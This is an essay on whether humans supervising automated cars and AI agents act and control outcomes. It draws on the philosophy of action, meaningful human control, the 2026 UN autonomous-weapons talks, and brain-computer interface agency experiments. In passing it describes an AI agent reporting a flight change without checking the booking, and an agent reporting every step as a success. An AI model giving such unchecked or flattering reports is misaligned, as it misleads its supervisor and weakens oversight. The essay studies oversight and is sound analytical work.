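# Shared guidance between human supervisors and AI systems under meaningful human control

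## The question and the ideas behind it

AI systems now carry out many tasks under human supervision. The person sets a goal, watches, approves steps or stands ready to stop the system, while the system works out the movements and corrects its own errors. Philosophers of action distinguish what an agent does, such as winking, from what merely happens, such as a twitch of the eyelid. This distinction is hard to apply to supervised systems because the person and the machine share the steering.

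A woman types the address of a railway station into her car's automated driving system and presses start. The car picks the lanes, slows behind a lorry, corrects for a side wind and parks at the station twenty minutes later. She has watched the road the whole way and touched nothing. Did she drive to the station, or did she press a button and then watch an event that happened to suit her? The same question arises when an office worker tells an AI agent to rebook a flight and watches the cursor move around the airline's page. Both people are supervisors, meaning humans who set, watch, approve or can stop what an AI system does. The car's software and the booking agent are the systems, which carry out the task and correct their own course.

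While the trip goes well, the answer matters little. But if the car swerves and clips a cyclist, people will want to know whether the swerve was hers and, as a separate question, whether she is to blame for it.

### When an intention causes the result by the wrong route

One answer is that she drove there because she meant to get there, and her intention caused what she did. This is close to the causal theory of action, which Donald Davidson gave its modern form in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* presents it as the standard theory. On this theory, behaviour is an intentional action when mental states that make sense of it from the agent's point of view cause it in the right way. For Davidson, these states were a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Many later versions use an intention instead.

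Davidson also held that one event can fit several descriptions, and that it is an action if the agent did it intentionally under at least one of them. Someone who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar has alerted the burglar, though not on purpose. By this standard the woman in the car has certainly acted, since she intentionally pressed start. But that answer covers only the press, which took a second, while the puzzle concerns the twenty minutes of steering that followed and the arrival at the end.

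Two stock cases show why the theory needs the words "in the right way". Davidson imagined a climber who holds another man on a rope and intends to rid himself of the weight and danger by loosening his grip. Having this intention unnerves him so badly that his hand goes slack. His intention caused the movement he intended, but he lost his grip rather than letting go. Philosophers call this basic deviance because the causal chain goes wrong between the intention and the bodily movement.

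In Roderick Chisholm's case, the problem comes later in the causal chain. A nephew intends to kill his uncle. While driving to the uncle's house, he accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. His intention led to the death, but he did not kill his uncle intentionally. This is consequential deviance, since the nephew's movements were his own and the causal chain went astray between those movements and the result.

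Keil explains why the difference matters in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* The nephew drove a car on purpose, whereas the climber did nothing at all, because the slackening of his hand was not intentional under any description. The same distinction applies to supervision. If a nervous twitch lands a supervisor's finger on "approve", she has not approved anything. If she deliberately approves a plan and the system reaches her goal through a freak sequence of events, she has acted, and the only doubt is whether the result counts as something she did.

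Jerome Shaffer suggested telling deviant routes from good ones by looking at the agent's plan. Under his rule, a person brings about an end intentionally only if they also bring about the means intentionally. This handles the case of the nephew, who never meant to run anybody over. Keil finds the rule too blunt, because every course of events departs a little from what the agent expected, most departures are harmless, and plans leave out most of the detail anyway. The objection is stronger for supervisors than for conventional drivers. The woman's plan contained an address and perhaps a rough idea of the route, but nothing about lanes or lorries, so there is very little in it to compare with the actual drive.

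Alvin Goldman proposed leaving the matter to neurophysiology, which would one day describe the normal way in which wants and beliefs produce movement. Keil replies that the distinction between normal and deviant causal chains is not found in nature. Physiologists could trace every step in the climber's arm and find no law of nature broken. Similarly, engineers could use a complete log of the car's computations to see what caused what, but someone would still have to judge whether the causal route was the right sort. Davidson thought it hopeless to spell out what the right sort of route is, and Keil defends him. People judging real cases therefore have no formula to apply, though some questions about the route are better than others.

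One of the better questions is how much of the path to the outcome lies beyond the supervisor's own body. A basic action, such as raising an arm, is one an agent does directly, not by doing something else. A non-basic action is done by means of another action, as when the agent signals by raising the arm. What a supervisor brings about is nearly always non-basic. She gets to the station by pressing start, and the office worker changes the flight by typing an instruction. Their basic actions are only a few finger movements, and the results people care about come afterwards. Basic deviance can therefore spoil only the press or the keystroke, while consequential deviance can occur anywhere on the rest of the path, which runs through a machine that keeps making its own corrections.

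A second reason to treat the causal theory with some care comes from Pacherie (2026), who observes in *Agency* that philosophers have mostly taken human intentional action as their model, and that this makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. A theory built for people with desires and beliefs applies clearly to the case of the woman's finger, but it explains much less about a steering system that holds a lane.

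### Guidance and guidance control

Harry Frankfurt rejected the causal theory in *The Problem of Action* (1978), arguing that a movement is an action if the agent guides it while it is happening, whatever its causal history. He began from the broader idea of purposive behaviour. Behaviour is purposive when its course can be adjusted to make up for interference, and when whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustments. Some mechanism must be ready to make those adjustments. The agent is acting if that readiness is her own, but if it belongs to a mechanism that is not the agent, the behaviour has a purpose without being anyone's action. A runner's sweating, for example, adjusts to keep her temperature down, but it is not something she does.

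Frankfurt had human bodies in mind, but his scheme also fits the car. The drive is purposive because the steering brings the car back when the wind pushes it sideways, but it is unclear whose guidance this is. Frankfurt allowed that a person can guide something without touching it, like his driver who coasts downhill ready to step in. We need a separate argument to decide whether that extends to someone who watches a machine make the corrections.

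Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, uses the deviant cases to argue for Frankfurt's side. The climber's case troubles us because he has lost control of his hand. If control is necessary for action, then causal history alone cannot settle what counts as an action, and the causal theory has a problem even if someone eventually finds a way to handle the counterexamples. Di Nucci concedes that this argument is a bit quick. The theory might not need a separate condition for control, because a causal theorist can try to explain control through the causes, for example by requiring that the intention keep guiding and sustaining the movement. Di Nucci thinks the attempts made so far fail. The dispute is unresolved, but we can judge cases without settling it, since both camps agree that the climber did not let go and that a good theory has to explain his loss of control. So it is reasonable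 to ask about any supervised behaviour both how it came about and who controlled it while it was happening.

In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza introduced a similar-sounding term, guidance control, for a different purpose: to explain when a person is morally responsible for what she does. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) describe the theory as having two conditions. First, the behaviour must come from a decision-making mechanism that is moderately responsive to reasons. Given strong reasons to act or to hold back, the mechanism recognises them and brings the person to comply across a fairly wide range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees that he ought to go out and help someone in the street, but cannot make himself do it, does not meet this condition. Second, the mechanism must be the agent's own, which rules out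 influences such as brainwashing. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which means seeing, on adequate evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those effects. For example, a person who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot afterwards blame the coin for the result.

Behaviour is an action if the agent guides it, but the agent's responsibility for it depends on guidance control. An agent may therefore act without being responsible. An addict who prepares a dose guides his hands precisely, so he is acting in Frankfurt's sense, but Fischer and Ravizza list drug addiction among the factors that can excuse. Someone may also be responsible for an event that nobody guided. A car owner who never has her brakes checked may have to answer for the damage if her parked car rolls into a fence at night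 while she is asleep.

Much confusion about AI systems comes from failing to separate what a person does from what she is responsible for. People infer that the supervisor must have done what the car did because she is responsible for it, or that she cannot be responsible because she did not do it. Neither inference is valid. The literature has not always made the distinction clearer. Di Nucci, for example, suggests that borrowing from Fischer and Ravizza is a promising way to develop Frankfurt's notion. That may well be a good research programme, but it needs an argument that a condition designed for blame also identifies what a person does.

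### Meaningful human control and the UN talks

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a political demand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven credit the principle to Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, which applied it to weapons able to select and attack targets without further human intervention. According to the principle, "humans not computers and their algorithms should ultimately remain in control" of decisions about lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars liked the formula. Its well-known defect was that nobody could say in detail what it required of a lawmaker or an engineer.

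Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply the detail, starting with the argument that a human "in the loop" may control nothing that matters. An operator whose only job is to push a button when a light comes on has a causal role but almost no information or choice. Even someone with a substantial causal role may be unable to respond properly in the circumstances, or may not understand what the system can do. The law gives them another reason to require more than causal influence. Criminal responsibility typically requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so a court will struggle to convict an operator who had none of these, even if a government wants to keep some human accountable.

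Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which humans decide and act, drawing on philosophers who hold that the mind can extend into tools and surroundings. Because the mechanism now includes the machine, they can adapt Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions to it, and they present both adapted conditions as necessary. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, which requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. Ownership becomes the tracing condition, which requires at least one human to understand the system and to understand that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

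This is a good foundation for a theory of responsibility but a weaker one for deciding who did what. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write throughout of human actions that autonomous systems "mediate", which assumes that the outcome is some human's action. That wording gives no argument about whether the woman drove to the station.

Governments have not settled the meaning of the phrase either. The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that an expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 working on an "instrument", and that states will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. Seven countries, including Austria and Brazil,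 had proposed treaty negotiations, and campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. That was not enough because the convention works by consensus. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that any single country can block an agreement. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons.

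*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed during the last night. At about two in the morning, it still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and the tone reflects this, but Jurist and ABC News describe the same result.

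The expert group adopted its report on 4 September, according to EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, Yu (2026) relays an account from anonymous sources that American and Russian diplomats spent the final fifteen hours of the talks cutting language from the report, including a requirement that operation of the weapons be "predictable and reliable".

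In its response to the Geneva decision, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Jurist notes that it repeated its call for binding rules to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Three days later its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, repeated the demand for human control in a speech to the UN Security Council (ICRC, 2026). Diplomats still use the phrase, but the convention has produced no binding definition of it, so anyone who has to judge a case must work from the philosophy.

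### Four tests, in order

Judging a case starts with a plain description of what the supervisor fixed, what the system decided for itself, and who could have changed what and when. Four tests can follow, and their order matters because the early ones concern action and the later ones concern control and responsibility.

The first question is whether the causal path from the supervisor's intention to the result was acceptable, including the part that runs through the system. If the path was deviant, she did not bring about the result intentionally, even if it was welcome. If the path was sound, it may still be unclear whether the steering along the way was hers. The second question, about readiness to intervene, is therefore whether she was prepared and able to correct the system's behaviour while it was going on. If she was, there is a case for calling the drive itself her action. Otherwise,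 she can claim only pressing start and whatever consequences the causal path allows.

Tracking is a test of whether the system would have behaved differently if the relevant human reasons or facts had been different. It can show that the system responds to human purposes, but not that the person in the seat was driving. Tracing requires a human who understands the system and knows that others may hold them responsible for what it does. That person need not be the supervisor, and may be an engineer who was not supervising the car at the time.

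## How to describe who steers what

"The car drove and she watched" describes the trip to the station too coarsely to support a verdict. It leaves out, for instance, that she chose when to leave and that either she or the software could have changed the speed. Traffic psychologists, control engineers and philosophers have each found a way to break such a task into parts. Their schemes pick out different facts, so a judge who uses only one will miss some.

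### Strategic, tactical and operational control

The psychologist John Michon divided the driver's task into strategic, tactical and operational levels, which Kuiken and Heijer (1995) describe with ordinary examples in *Driver support systems and traffic safety*. At the strategic level, drivers plan the journey and find their way to their destination. At the tactical level, they manoeuvre among other vehicles and respond to road conditions. At the operational level, they use the steering wheel and pedals. Decisions at higher levels limit those at lower levels. For example, a driver who has decided to leave the motorway has to get into the exit lane, which largely determines how she steers.

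On this scheme, the woman and the car shared the strategic level, because she typed the address and the software chose the route. The car held the other two levels alone. Two controllers can also share the operational level by handling different controls. With adaptive cruise control, for example, the system keeps the distance to the car in front while the driver steers.

The engineering body SAE International grades automated driving from 0 to 5 by a similar division of labour. *Human behaviour with automated driving systems* (Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2019) describes the grades. At level 1 the system handles either steering or speed. At level 2 it handles both, while the driver has to look out for hazards and supervise. At level 3 it does all the driving, but the user must respond if it signals for help. At levels 4 and 5 nobody has to respond. A judge can learn from a grade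 what the design assumed about the person, which may differ from what she did. SAE calls the grades descriptive and technical, not legal. Knowing that a car was level 2 therefore doesn't establish that the driver was steering, or that she was at fault.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, find two further gaps in Michon's model. If control at any level counts, a person controls a car merely because it follows her very general plan, even when she holds "very loose reins" and doesn't understand how the car carries it out. The model also treats human and artificial controllers alike. Software has operational control as long as the car does what the software computes, and the model doesn't account for the fact that only a human can be held responsible for the result.

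The levels also leave out the work of supervising. Heikoop and colleagues counted the behaviours a newly licensed European driver needs: 128 skills, 254 rules and 65 "knowledge-based" behaviours, meaning reasoned responses to unfamiliar situations. With level 2 automation, the skills fall to 114 and the rules to 250, but the knowledge-based behaviours rise to 81. The team relied on inference where the literature had gaps, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight. The direction of change is plausible, however, because a driver who hands over the pedals must also understand what the automation is doing.

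### Planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, studied that job for much of his career and called it supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) lists five functions of the supervisor. She plans what the computer should do and teaches it the plan by entering instructions. She then monitors the automatic operation, making small adjustments to its settings as it runs. She intervenes by interrupting the automatic control to stop a task, start another or deal with an emergency. Afterwards she learns from what happened to plan better.

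These functions work at different speeds. The woman in the car can raise the set speed, which is part of monitoring, within a second or two. Cancelling the trip and entering another address takes longer. Learning that the station approach is always blocked on Fridays will only help her next week. Evidence that someone carefully reviewed a system for months may matter a great deal to responsibility, but it doesn't show that anyone was steering at the moment of an accident.

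Sheridan's scheme also describes feedback. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984), a high-level loop runs through the human and the computer, and a low-level loop runs between the computer and the process it controls. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that because the supervisor sees and acts through the computer, she may be unable to tell whether it is adjusting to feedback or just carrying out her instructions without checking the results. For example, an office worker might use software to rebook a flight. An agent that reads the airline's page and changes its plan when a fare disappears is steering the task, while a simple script that clicks at fixed positions on the page is not, but the two may look the same on her screen.

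Sheridan also gives a longer version of the list, which adds discovering when the system fails or finishes its task. This is worth keeping because a supervisor can watch carefully and still miss either event.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies the five functions to AI agents. In its main example, the head of a research group has an agent that sorts her correspondence, drafts routine replies and declines minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. She plans and teaches before the agent starts, by configuring and prompting it, and learns afterwards by inspecting what it did. Monitoring and intervening happen while the agent runs, and they are the weak part of the arrangement, because attention drifts and approving every message would take up the time the agent was meant to save. Baum and colleagues conclude that much of the supervision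 has to happen before and after the agent acts, with the agent referring some matters back to her under conditions she has set in advance. This is sensible advice for running an agent, but it means that if someone later disputes what the agent did, there may be no record of human involvement at the time it acted.

The five functions indicate little about how much the supervisor left open. For example, saying "Take me to the station" and listing every turn are both teaching. A function also doesn't always belong to the human. Sheridan and Hennessy note that in nuclear power plants, electronics trigger the main safeguards in extreme emergencies, while operators take the follow-up actions and manage less threatening failures themselves.

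### Starting, guiding and vetoing

A philosophical scheme comes from work on brain-computer interfaces, devices that turn brain signals into commands for a machine such as a robotic arm. A person can use one to drive a wheelchair without moving a muscle, so there is no bodily movement to examine. *Doing Things with Thoughts* (Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues, 2018) instead distinguishes three powers the person may have over the machine's movement. She may start it with a go-command, guide its execution, or veto it by stopping it partway. The paper calls the second power "guidance control", meaning the ability to alter a movement as it unfolds. Because Fischer and Ravizza use that term for a condition for responsibility, "guiding execution" is a safer name.

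How much a user can guide a device depends heavily on the kind of command it accepts. With goal selection, the user gives a command such as "drive to the bathroom" and the wheelchair does the rest. With process control, she gives a series of commands, such as "right, right, right", and can redirect the chair as it goes. Steinert and colleagues compare goal selection to an autopilot and hold that people using it don't guide execution at all. The woman gave the go-command for her drive and could have vetoed it, but by that standard she guided none of it while the automation was on.

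The human may not even give the command to start. Engineers are working on interfaces that predict what the user wants and start moving without being told. An AI agent with standing permission to rebook cancelled flights raises the same difficulty. If it buys a ticket while its owner is asleep, she has authorised that type of purchase but did not start this one.

Vetoes also differ, so "she could have stopped it" can be true of people in very different positions. Some brain-computer interfaces respond only while the user keeps her attention on a target, so she can stop the movement just by letting her mind wander. Sheridan and Hennessy describe a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to reverse the automatic closing. The lift operator has to notice something and act, and so does the woman in the car, because the car would carry on if her attention lapsed.

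Steinert and colleagues suggest that a movement may be the person's action if she starts it or guides it, provided the other conditions for action hold. They doubt that the power to stop it is enough. Their suggestion about starting seems too generous for long tasks. A go-command to a robotic arm might cover a few seconds of reaching for a cup, but the woman's go-command covered twenty minutes of decisions that her plan had left open. Their scheme also leaves out who set the goal. Someone who presses start on a route that a dispatcher programmed gives the go-command without having planned anything, and a judge would need Michon's levels or Sheridan's functions to see this.

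### What the supervisor intends

Supervisors and manual drivers also differ in what they intend. Pacherie distinguishes future-directed, present-directed and motor intentions. A future-directed intention comes before the action, represents it as a whole and specifies only its type, such as going to the station by car. A present-directed intention fits the plan to the situation at hand, as when a driver decides to overtake this lorry now. A motor intention governs the fine detail of the bodily movement, such as the exact turn of the wrists on the wheel. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, use the names distal, proximal and motor, and describe the three as operating at different levels of action control. (Theorists of meaningful human control use "distal" and "proximal" in a related way, for the reasons that a system ought to follow.)

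A person driving by hand normally has all three intentions. A supervisor often has the future-directed intention, because she usually chose the goal. She has a present-directed one only when she faces a particular choice, for instance when the car prompts her to confirm an overtaking manoeuvre or the booking agent shows her the 14:10 flight and its price. She never has a motor intention for what the system does. When she pressed start, her motor intention was only to move her finger to the button, and no movement of her body turned the wheel. Steinert and colleagues observe the same in people who paint through a brain-computer interface. These painters plan a picture and direct their attention to a particular tool, but they have no motor intention because there is no bodily movement to guide.

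The supervisor's lack of detailed intentions may count against her less than it seems to. Brozzo, in *Motor Intentions*, argues that some of Pacherie's motor intentions don't meet the constraints that intentions should meet. If so, ordinary drivers don't intend all their finest adjustments either. Steinert and colleagues describe a man who makes countless automatic movements while driving from Paris to Rome, and remark that it would be strange to deny that the drive is an action. So the lack of detailed intentions can't by itself show that the woman was not driving. A better reason to doubt that she was is that her automatic corrections come from a machine, while the man's come from his own trained habits.

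### Taking turns, dividing by level and blending

A human and a system can share a task by taking turns. In a dual-mode car, the driver switches the automation on and takes back direct control by touching the wheel or pedals. A time-stamped log will usually show who was steering at a given moment. But according to Heikoop and colleagues, most of the known human problems with these cars occur around handovers. One is mode confusion, in which people lose track of what the automation is doing. If a driver has let go because she believes the system is steering, when it has just switched itself off, a log that lists her as the controller is accurate but misleading.

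When the human sets the goals and the system carries them out, they divide the steering by level, and there may be no handover. Both contribute throughout the task, as in the drive to the station or the research head's correspondence. It is then more useful to identify who decided each feature of the outcome. If the agent turns down a journalist, the research head may have decided that minor requests should be refused, while the agent decided that this request was minor.

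In blended control, both parties act on one control at the same moment. A driver turns the wheel, for example, while a lane-keeping system applies its own correction. The simplest rule for combining the two is a weighted average:

output = a × human command + (1 − a) × system command

Here a is the human's share of the authority, between 0 and 1. In this hypothetical example, a is 0.25 and positive angles mean a turn to the right. If the driver commands +10° and the system commands −2°, the output is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−2) = 2.5 − 1.5 = +1°. The car turns slightly to the right, at an angle that neither the driver nor the system commanded.

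Now suppose the road required +4°, and the commands were +10° from the driver and +2° from the system. The output is 2.5 + 1.5 = +4°, which is correct only because two errors cancel. The driver's command was 6° too high, which added 1.5° after weighting, and the system's was 2° too low, which subtracted 1.5°. The output is sensitive to both commands, since one more degree from the driver changes it by a quarter of a degree and one more from the system by three quarters. Such sensitivity is usually good evidence of control, but here the output is correct by accident. If the driver had commanded the proper +4°, the output would have been only +2.5° and the car would have turned too little.

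The verdict changes if she has feedback. She might feel the system holding the wheel back, see the car turning too little and push harder until it follows the bend. She may well end up at +10° while the system stays at +2°, so the logged numbers are the same as before. But this time she was aiming at +4° rather than overestimating the bend, and she had to command +10° to get there. To tell luck from skill, a judge needs to know what she was aiming at and what she could perceive, as well as what she commanded. Whether two parties whose errors cancel have jointly done anything is a separate question.

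### The facts to record

A judge can work from a short record, with a fresh set of entries whenever control changes hands:

- Who started the behaviour, and with what instruction. A command to make this booking is different from a standing permission to make bookings.
- Who got feedback while it was going on, and in what form. The view through a windscreen, a progress bar and a log that someone reads the next day support very different corrections.
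- Who could correct the behaviour without ending it, and in which respects. In blended control, this includes the weight that each command carried.
- How quickly a correction could take effect, compared with how quickly things were going wrong.
- Who could stop it, by what means, and what the system would have done if nobody acted.

A description needs separate entries for what a person could do and what she did. The woman in the car started the drive by entering an address and pressing a button. She saw the road, and the car's sensors measured it independently. She could have changed the set speed or the destination, but she would have had to take the wheel to choose a different lane. Pressing the brake would have ended the automated driving at once, and unless she pressed it, the car would have kept going. She did none of these things. If the car had swerved towards a cyclist, the most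 important entry would probably have been how much time she had left to intervene.

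## When another agent sits between intention and result

A system chose the lanes and speeds on the way to the station, so it is still an open question whether the woman's intention produced her arrival in the right way. In the cases of the climber and the nephew, the path from intention to result went wrong by accident. It can also go wrong without an accident, when another agent notices what the first intends and decides to bring it about. Philosophers have discussed these intermediary-agent cases, in which the path runs through another agent's intentional action, since the 1970s. Their examples involve nerves and wires, but an AI system with aims of its own would occupy the same place on the path.

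### The neurophysiologist and the assistant

Many causal theorists deal with deviance by adding a sensitivity condition, which requires that if the content of the intention had been different, the behaviour would have differed to match. The climber fails this condition because his nerves would have made his whole hand go slack even if he had intended to let go one finger at a time.

In 1979 Christopher Peacocke described a case that meets the condition but still seems wrong. A neurophysiologist reads from a patient's brain which movement she intends, and decides to stimulate the nerves to her muscles to produce exactly that movement. If she intends to raise her left arm, it goes up, and if she had intended to raise her right arm, that would have gone up instead. Peacocke denied that the patient raises her arm, because agents have to originate their own actions. He therefore added the requirement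 that the chain from intention to behaviour "should not run through the intentions of another person".

Ten years later John Bishop described an assistant who holds together the wires that connect a patient's nerves. The patient could not move if the assistant let go, so her movements depend on his intentional action. Yet it is hard to deny that she raises her own arm. Aguilar's *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* compares the assistant's role to that of the patient's own nerves, which also only connect her intentions to her movements.

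Peacocke's ban excludes the assistant as well as the neurophysiologist. Aguilar finds this arbitrary, and especially awkward for a causal theorist. On the causal theory, causes can run through nerves, wires and actions alike, so its defenders must explain what goes wrong when one link is another person's action. One could also accept that the neurophysiologist's patient acts, but Aguilar thinks strong intuitions count against this.

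Power steering plays a role like the assistant's, since it passes the driver's movements on to the wheels. Software that picks the lanes is harder to classify. Like the neurophysiologist, it carries out what the woman wants, but it is not obvious that it decides anything in the sense that he does.

### Where the feedback goes

Bishop thought the difference between his case and Peacocke's lay in control. Agents regulate most actions as they unfold. While an arm rises, signals about its position return to the brain, and the agent uses them to adjust the movement. In Bishop's case, the assistant leaves this loop intact. In Peacocke's case, if anyone receives the signals, it is the neurophysiologist, who watches the arm and adjusts the stimulation. Something still matches the movement to the patient's intention, but the patient does not regulate it.

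Bishop built this into a full set of conditions. An agent performs a basic action, he held, if and only if:

1. she has a basic intention to perform it;
2. her having that intention causes behaviour of the right type;
3. the mechanism that leads from the intention to the behaviour satisfies the sensitivity condition;
4. if the mechanism involves feedback, the signal returns to her own central mental processes "if to anyone's".

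He called the result the "Final Breakthrough", because he believed that these conditions were jointly sufficient as well as necessary.

The last three words of the fourth condition weaken it, so that Bishop excludes only feedback that goes to somebody else and not to the agent. He does not require feedback at all, so a flick of the finger that ends before any signal can return may still be an action. Feedback also doesn't have to reach the agent, as long as it reaches nobody else. A reflex loop in the spinal cord can smooth a movement without any signal reaching anyone's central mental processes, and the movement can still be the agent's.

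He does not make clear whether the condition is met when both receive the signal. Read literally, the condition is met, because the signal does return to the agent. A stricter reading would require that nobody else receive it.

### Relayed and faked feedback

Aguilar challenges the literal reading by supposing that the neurophysiologist, besides stimulating the patient's nerves, also relays the signals from her arm back to her brain, so that she receives the feedback too. All four conditions hold, but the neurophysiologist still decides every movement. Bishop cannot reply that a second agent is unable to relay signals back to the patient, because he allowed the assistant to relay them to her muscles. He could adopt the stricter reading instead, but Aguilar answers that this assumes the point in dispute. The stricter reading also has the strange consequence that a patient would no longer be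 raising her own arm if a physiotherapist tapped the signals from her nerves and watched them on a monitor.

People who supervise AI agents depend on relayed feedback all the time. The office worker follows what is happening to her flight through the agent's messages on her screen. She may get a message about every fare it finds and still be unable to change anything, like the patient who feels her arm rise. Receiving feedback therefore doesn't prove that a person has control, because she also needs some way to use it.

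In Aguilar's other objection, a person has to control a movement by sight, but mirrors and fake images supply what she sees. She might still happen to move as she intends. In that case her intention causes the movement, the mechanism is sensitive and the feedback goes to her alone, but the movement matches her intention only by accident. A 1963 experiment that Aguilar mentions produced a similar illusion. T. I. Nielsen showed people another person's hand moving in step with their own, and they firmly believed that they were seeing and guiding their own hand.

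Bishop could answer by requiring that the feedback come from the movement itself. That seems the right repair, but Aguilar points out that it isn't in Bishop's proposal and that it raises an old problem in the theory of knowledge, which is how to distinguish a signal that carries information about something from one that merely happens to be correct. The same problem arises when an AI agent writes "Your flight has been changed" without checking the booking, just because such messages usually follow the last step. If the change did go through, the message is true, but the office worker is relying on the equivalent of a fake image.

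Aguilar also asks whether the basic intention that starts a movement is the same one that regulates it, a question Bishop leaves open. The answer matters more for a twenty-minute drive than for an arm movement, because the woman formed her intention at the start and may have spent most of the journey thinking about her meeting.

These objections defeat Bishop's claim to have found a complete definition, but they don't make feedback irrelevant. A supervisor who received none could not have been correcting the system as it went along. If she did receive some, it is worth finding out where it came from and whether she could act on it.

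### People who felt control they did not have

Experiments with brain-computer interfaces show how reliable a supervisor's report is when she says she was in control because she felt the system respond to her. In these experiments, researchers can cut the link between a person's intention and a movement while leaving what the person sees almost unchanged.

Bashford and Mehring (2016), in *Ownership and Agency of an Independent Supernumerary Hand*, fitted 36 people with electrode caps and projected a virtual hand onto the table between their real hands. They told participants that the computer would recognise when they imagined the virtual hand closing, and would then close it. The cap was not connected, and the hand closed at random, with a probability of 80%, on each of the 100 trials in which a participant tried to move it. When asked afterwards about feeling in control, the median participant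 chose the second-strongest level of agreement on a seven-step scale. Only seven of the 36 gave a neutral or negative answer.

When the virtual hand appeared to break its fingers, with a cracking sound, the participants' skin conductance also rose far more in blocks where they supposedly controlled the hand than in blocks where they knew they did not, although they imagined the same movement in both. Eight participants later repeated only the blocks without supposed control, and none reported the illusion. The illusion therefore depended on believing they controlled the hand as well as on seeing it close at the right moments.

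This does not refute Bishop, who requires the intention to cause the behaviour, because here the intention caused nothing. But the participants had a suitable intention, saw the intended movement on most trials and sincerely reported control. A judge who relied on those three facts would have misjudged the case.

In another experiment, researchers deliberately altered how a working interface responded. Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, trained 15 people to move a cursor left or right by imagining that they were clasping the corresponding hand. After each trial, the participants said whether they had felt in control. In the first of two studies, they said yes on 84% of trials when the cursor followed their brain signals without added delay, and on 58% when it was delayed by 3.75 seconds. When the researchers reversed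 the cursor's direction, so that imagining the left hand moved it right, yes answers fell to between 20% and 34% of trials, although the participants' brain signals were still moving it.

On some trials the cursor moved at random, regardless of the participant's brain activity. People still felt in control on about 39% of these trials, with large differences between individuals. They were more likely to claim control the more often the cursor moved in the direction they intended, and were as likely as not to claim it when the cursor moved that way about 65% of the time. How well the computer could read the intended direction from their brain signals explained almost nothing more about their answers, so people judged their control mostly by whether they were getting the result they wanted.

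A supervisor is likely to make the same mistake when a task goes well. When the booking agent's cursor moves towards the flight she had in mind, she feels that she caused it. The experiments used short, unfamiliar tasks with simple displays, so their percentages can't be applied to driving or office work. Still, the experiments are a good reason not to treat "I was on top of it the whole time" as evidence of guidance without independent support.

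People can also feel that they control another person's movements. *Agency and responsibility over virtual movements* (Nierula, Spanlang et al., 2020) cites an earlier finding that this happens when someone sees another person's hand where her own should be and hears a command for each movement before it occurs. She feels that the movements are hers, although the other person makes all of them.

However, *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (Caspar, De Beir and colleagues, 2021) found that people with less control over a robotic hand felt less agency. Participants pressed a key with the hand by imagining a hand movement, and the researchers deliberately kept those who controlled it poorly so that they could compare different levels of control. The feeling of agency therefore carries some information about control, though perhaps only because better control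 produces more of the results that people want.

The feeling of agency also changes with the method of control. Nierula and colleagues had people move a virtual arm towards a button, either by imagining the arm movement or by looking at the button while it flickered. The 29 participants whose results they analysed had the same goal and saw the same kind of movement either way, but felt more agency when they imagined moving the arm. If that holds for other interfaces, a steering wheel may feel more like control than a text box, even when both give the person equal influence.

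Designers can deliberately increase a user's sense of agency. *Mine Works Better*, a study of virtual reality and brain-computer interfaces, describes work in which ratings of agency over a robot's movements rose from 3.1 to 4.6 out of 7 when researchers added some false successes to the real ones. It also reports that such flattering feedback has helped weak users improve but made good users worse. An AI agent that reports every step as a success might similarly leave a competent supervisor more confident and less able to correct it.

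### A machine in the neurophysiologist's place

Engineers have since built something close to Peacocke's case. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a tetraplegic man who has an implant in his motor cortex. When he tries to move his hand, software decodes which of four movements he is attempting, and a sleeve of electrodes stimulates his muscles to produce it. The sleeve sometimes produced the opposite movement, opening his hand when he was trying to close it. A virtual hand laid over his real one showed either the decoded movement or its opposite.

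The participant consistently said he had generated the movement when what he saw and what he felt both matched the decoded movement, and consistently denied it when neither did. When only one matched, his answers varied, and they correlated with the timing of a brain rhythm in the half second before the movement but hardly at all with which one matched. A decoded attempt set off the movement on every trial, so his answers cannot have depended simply on whether his brain had triggered it.

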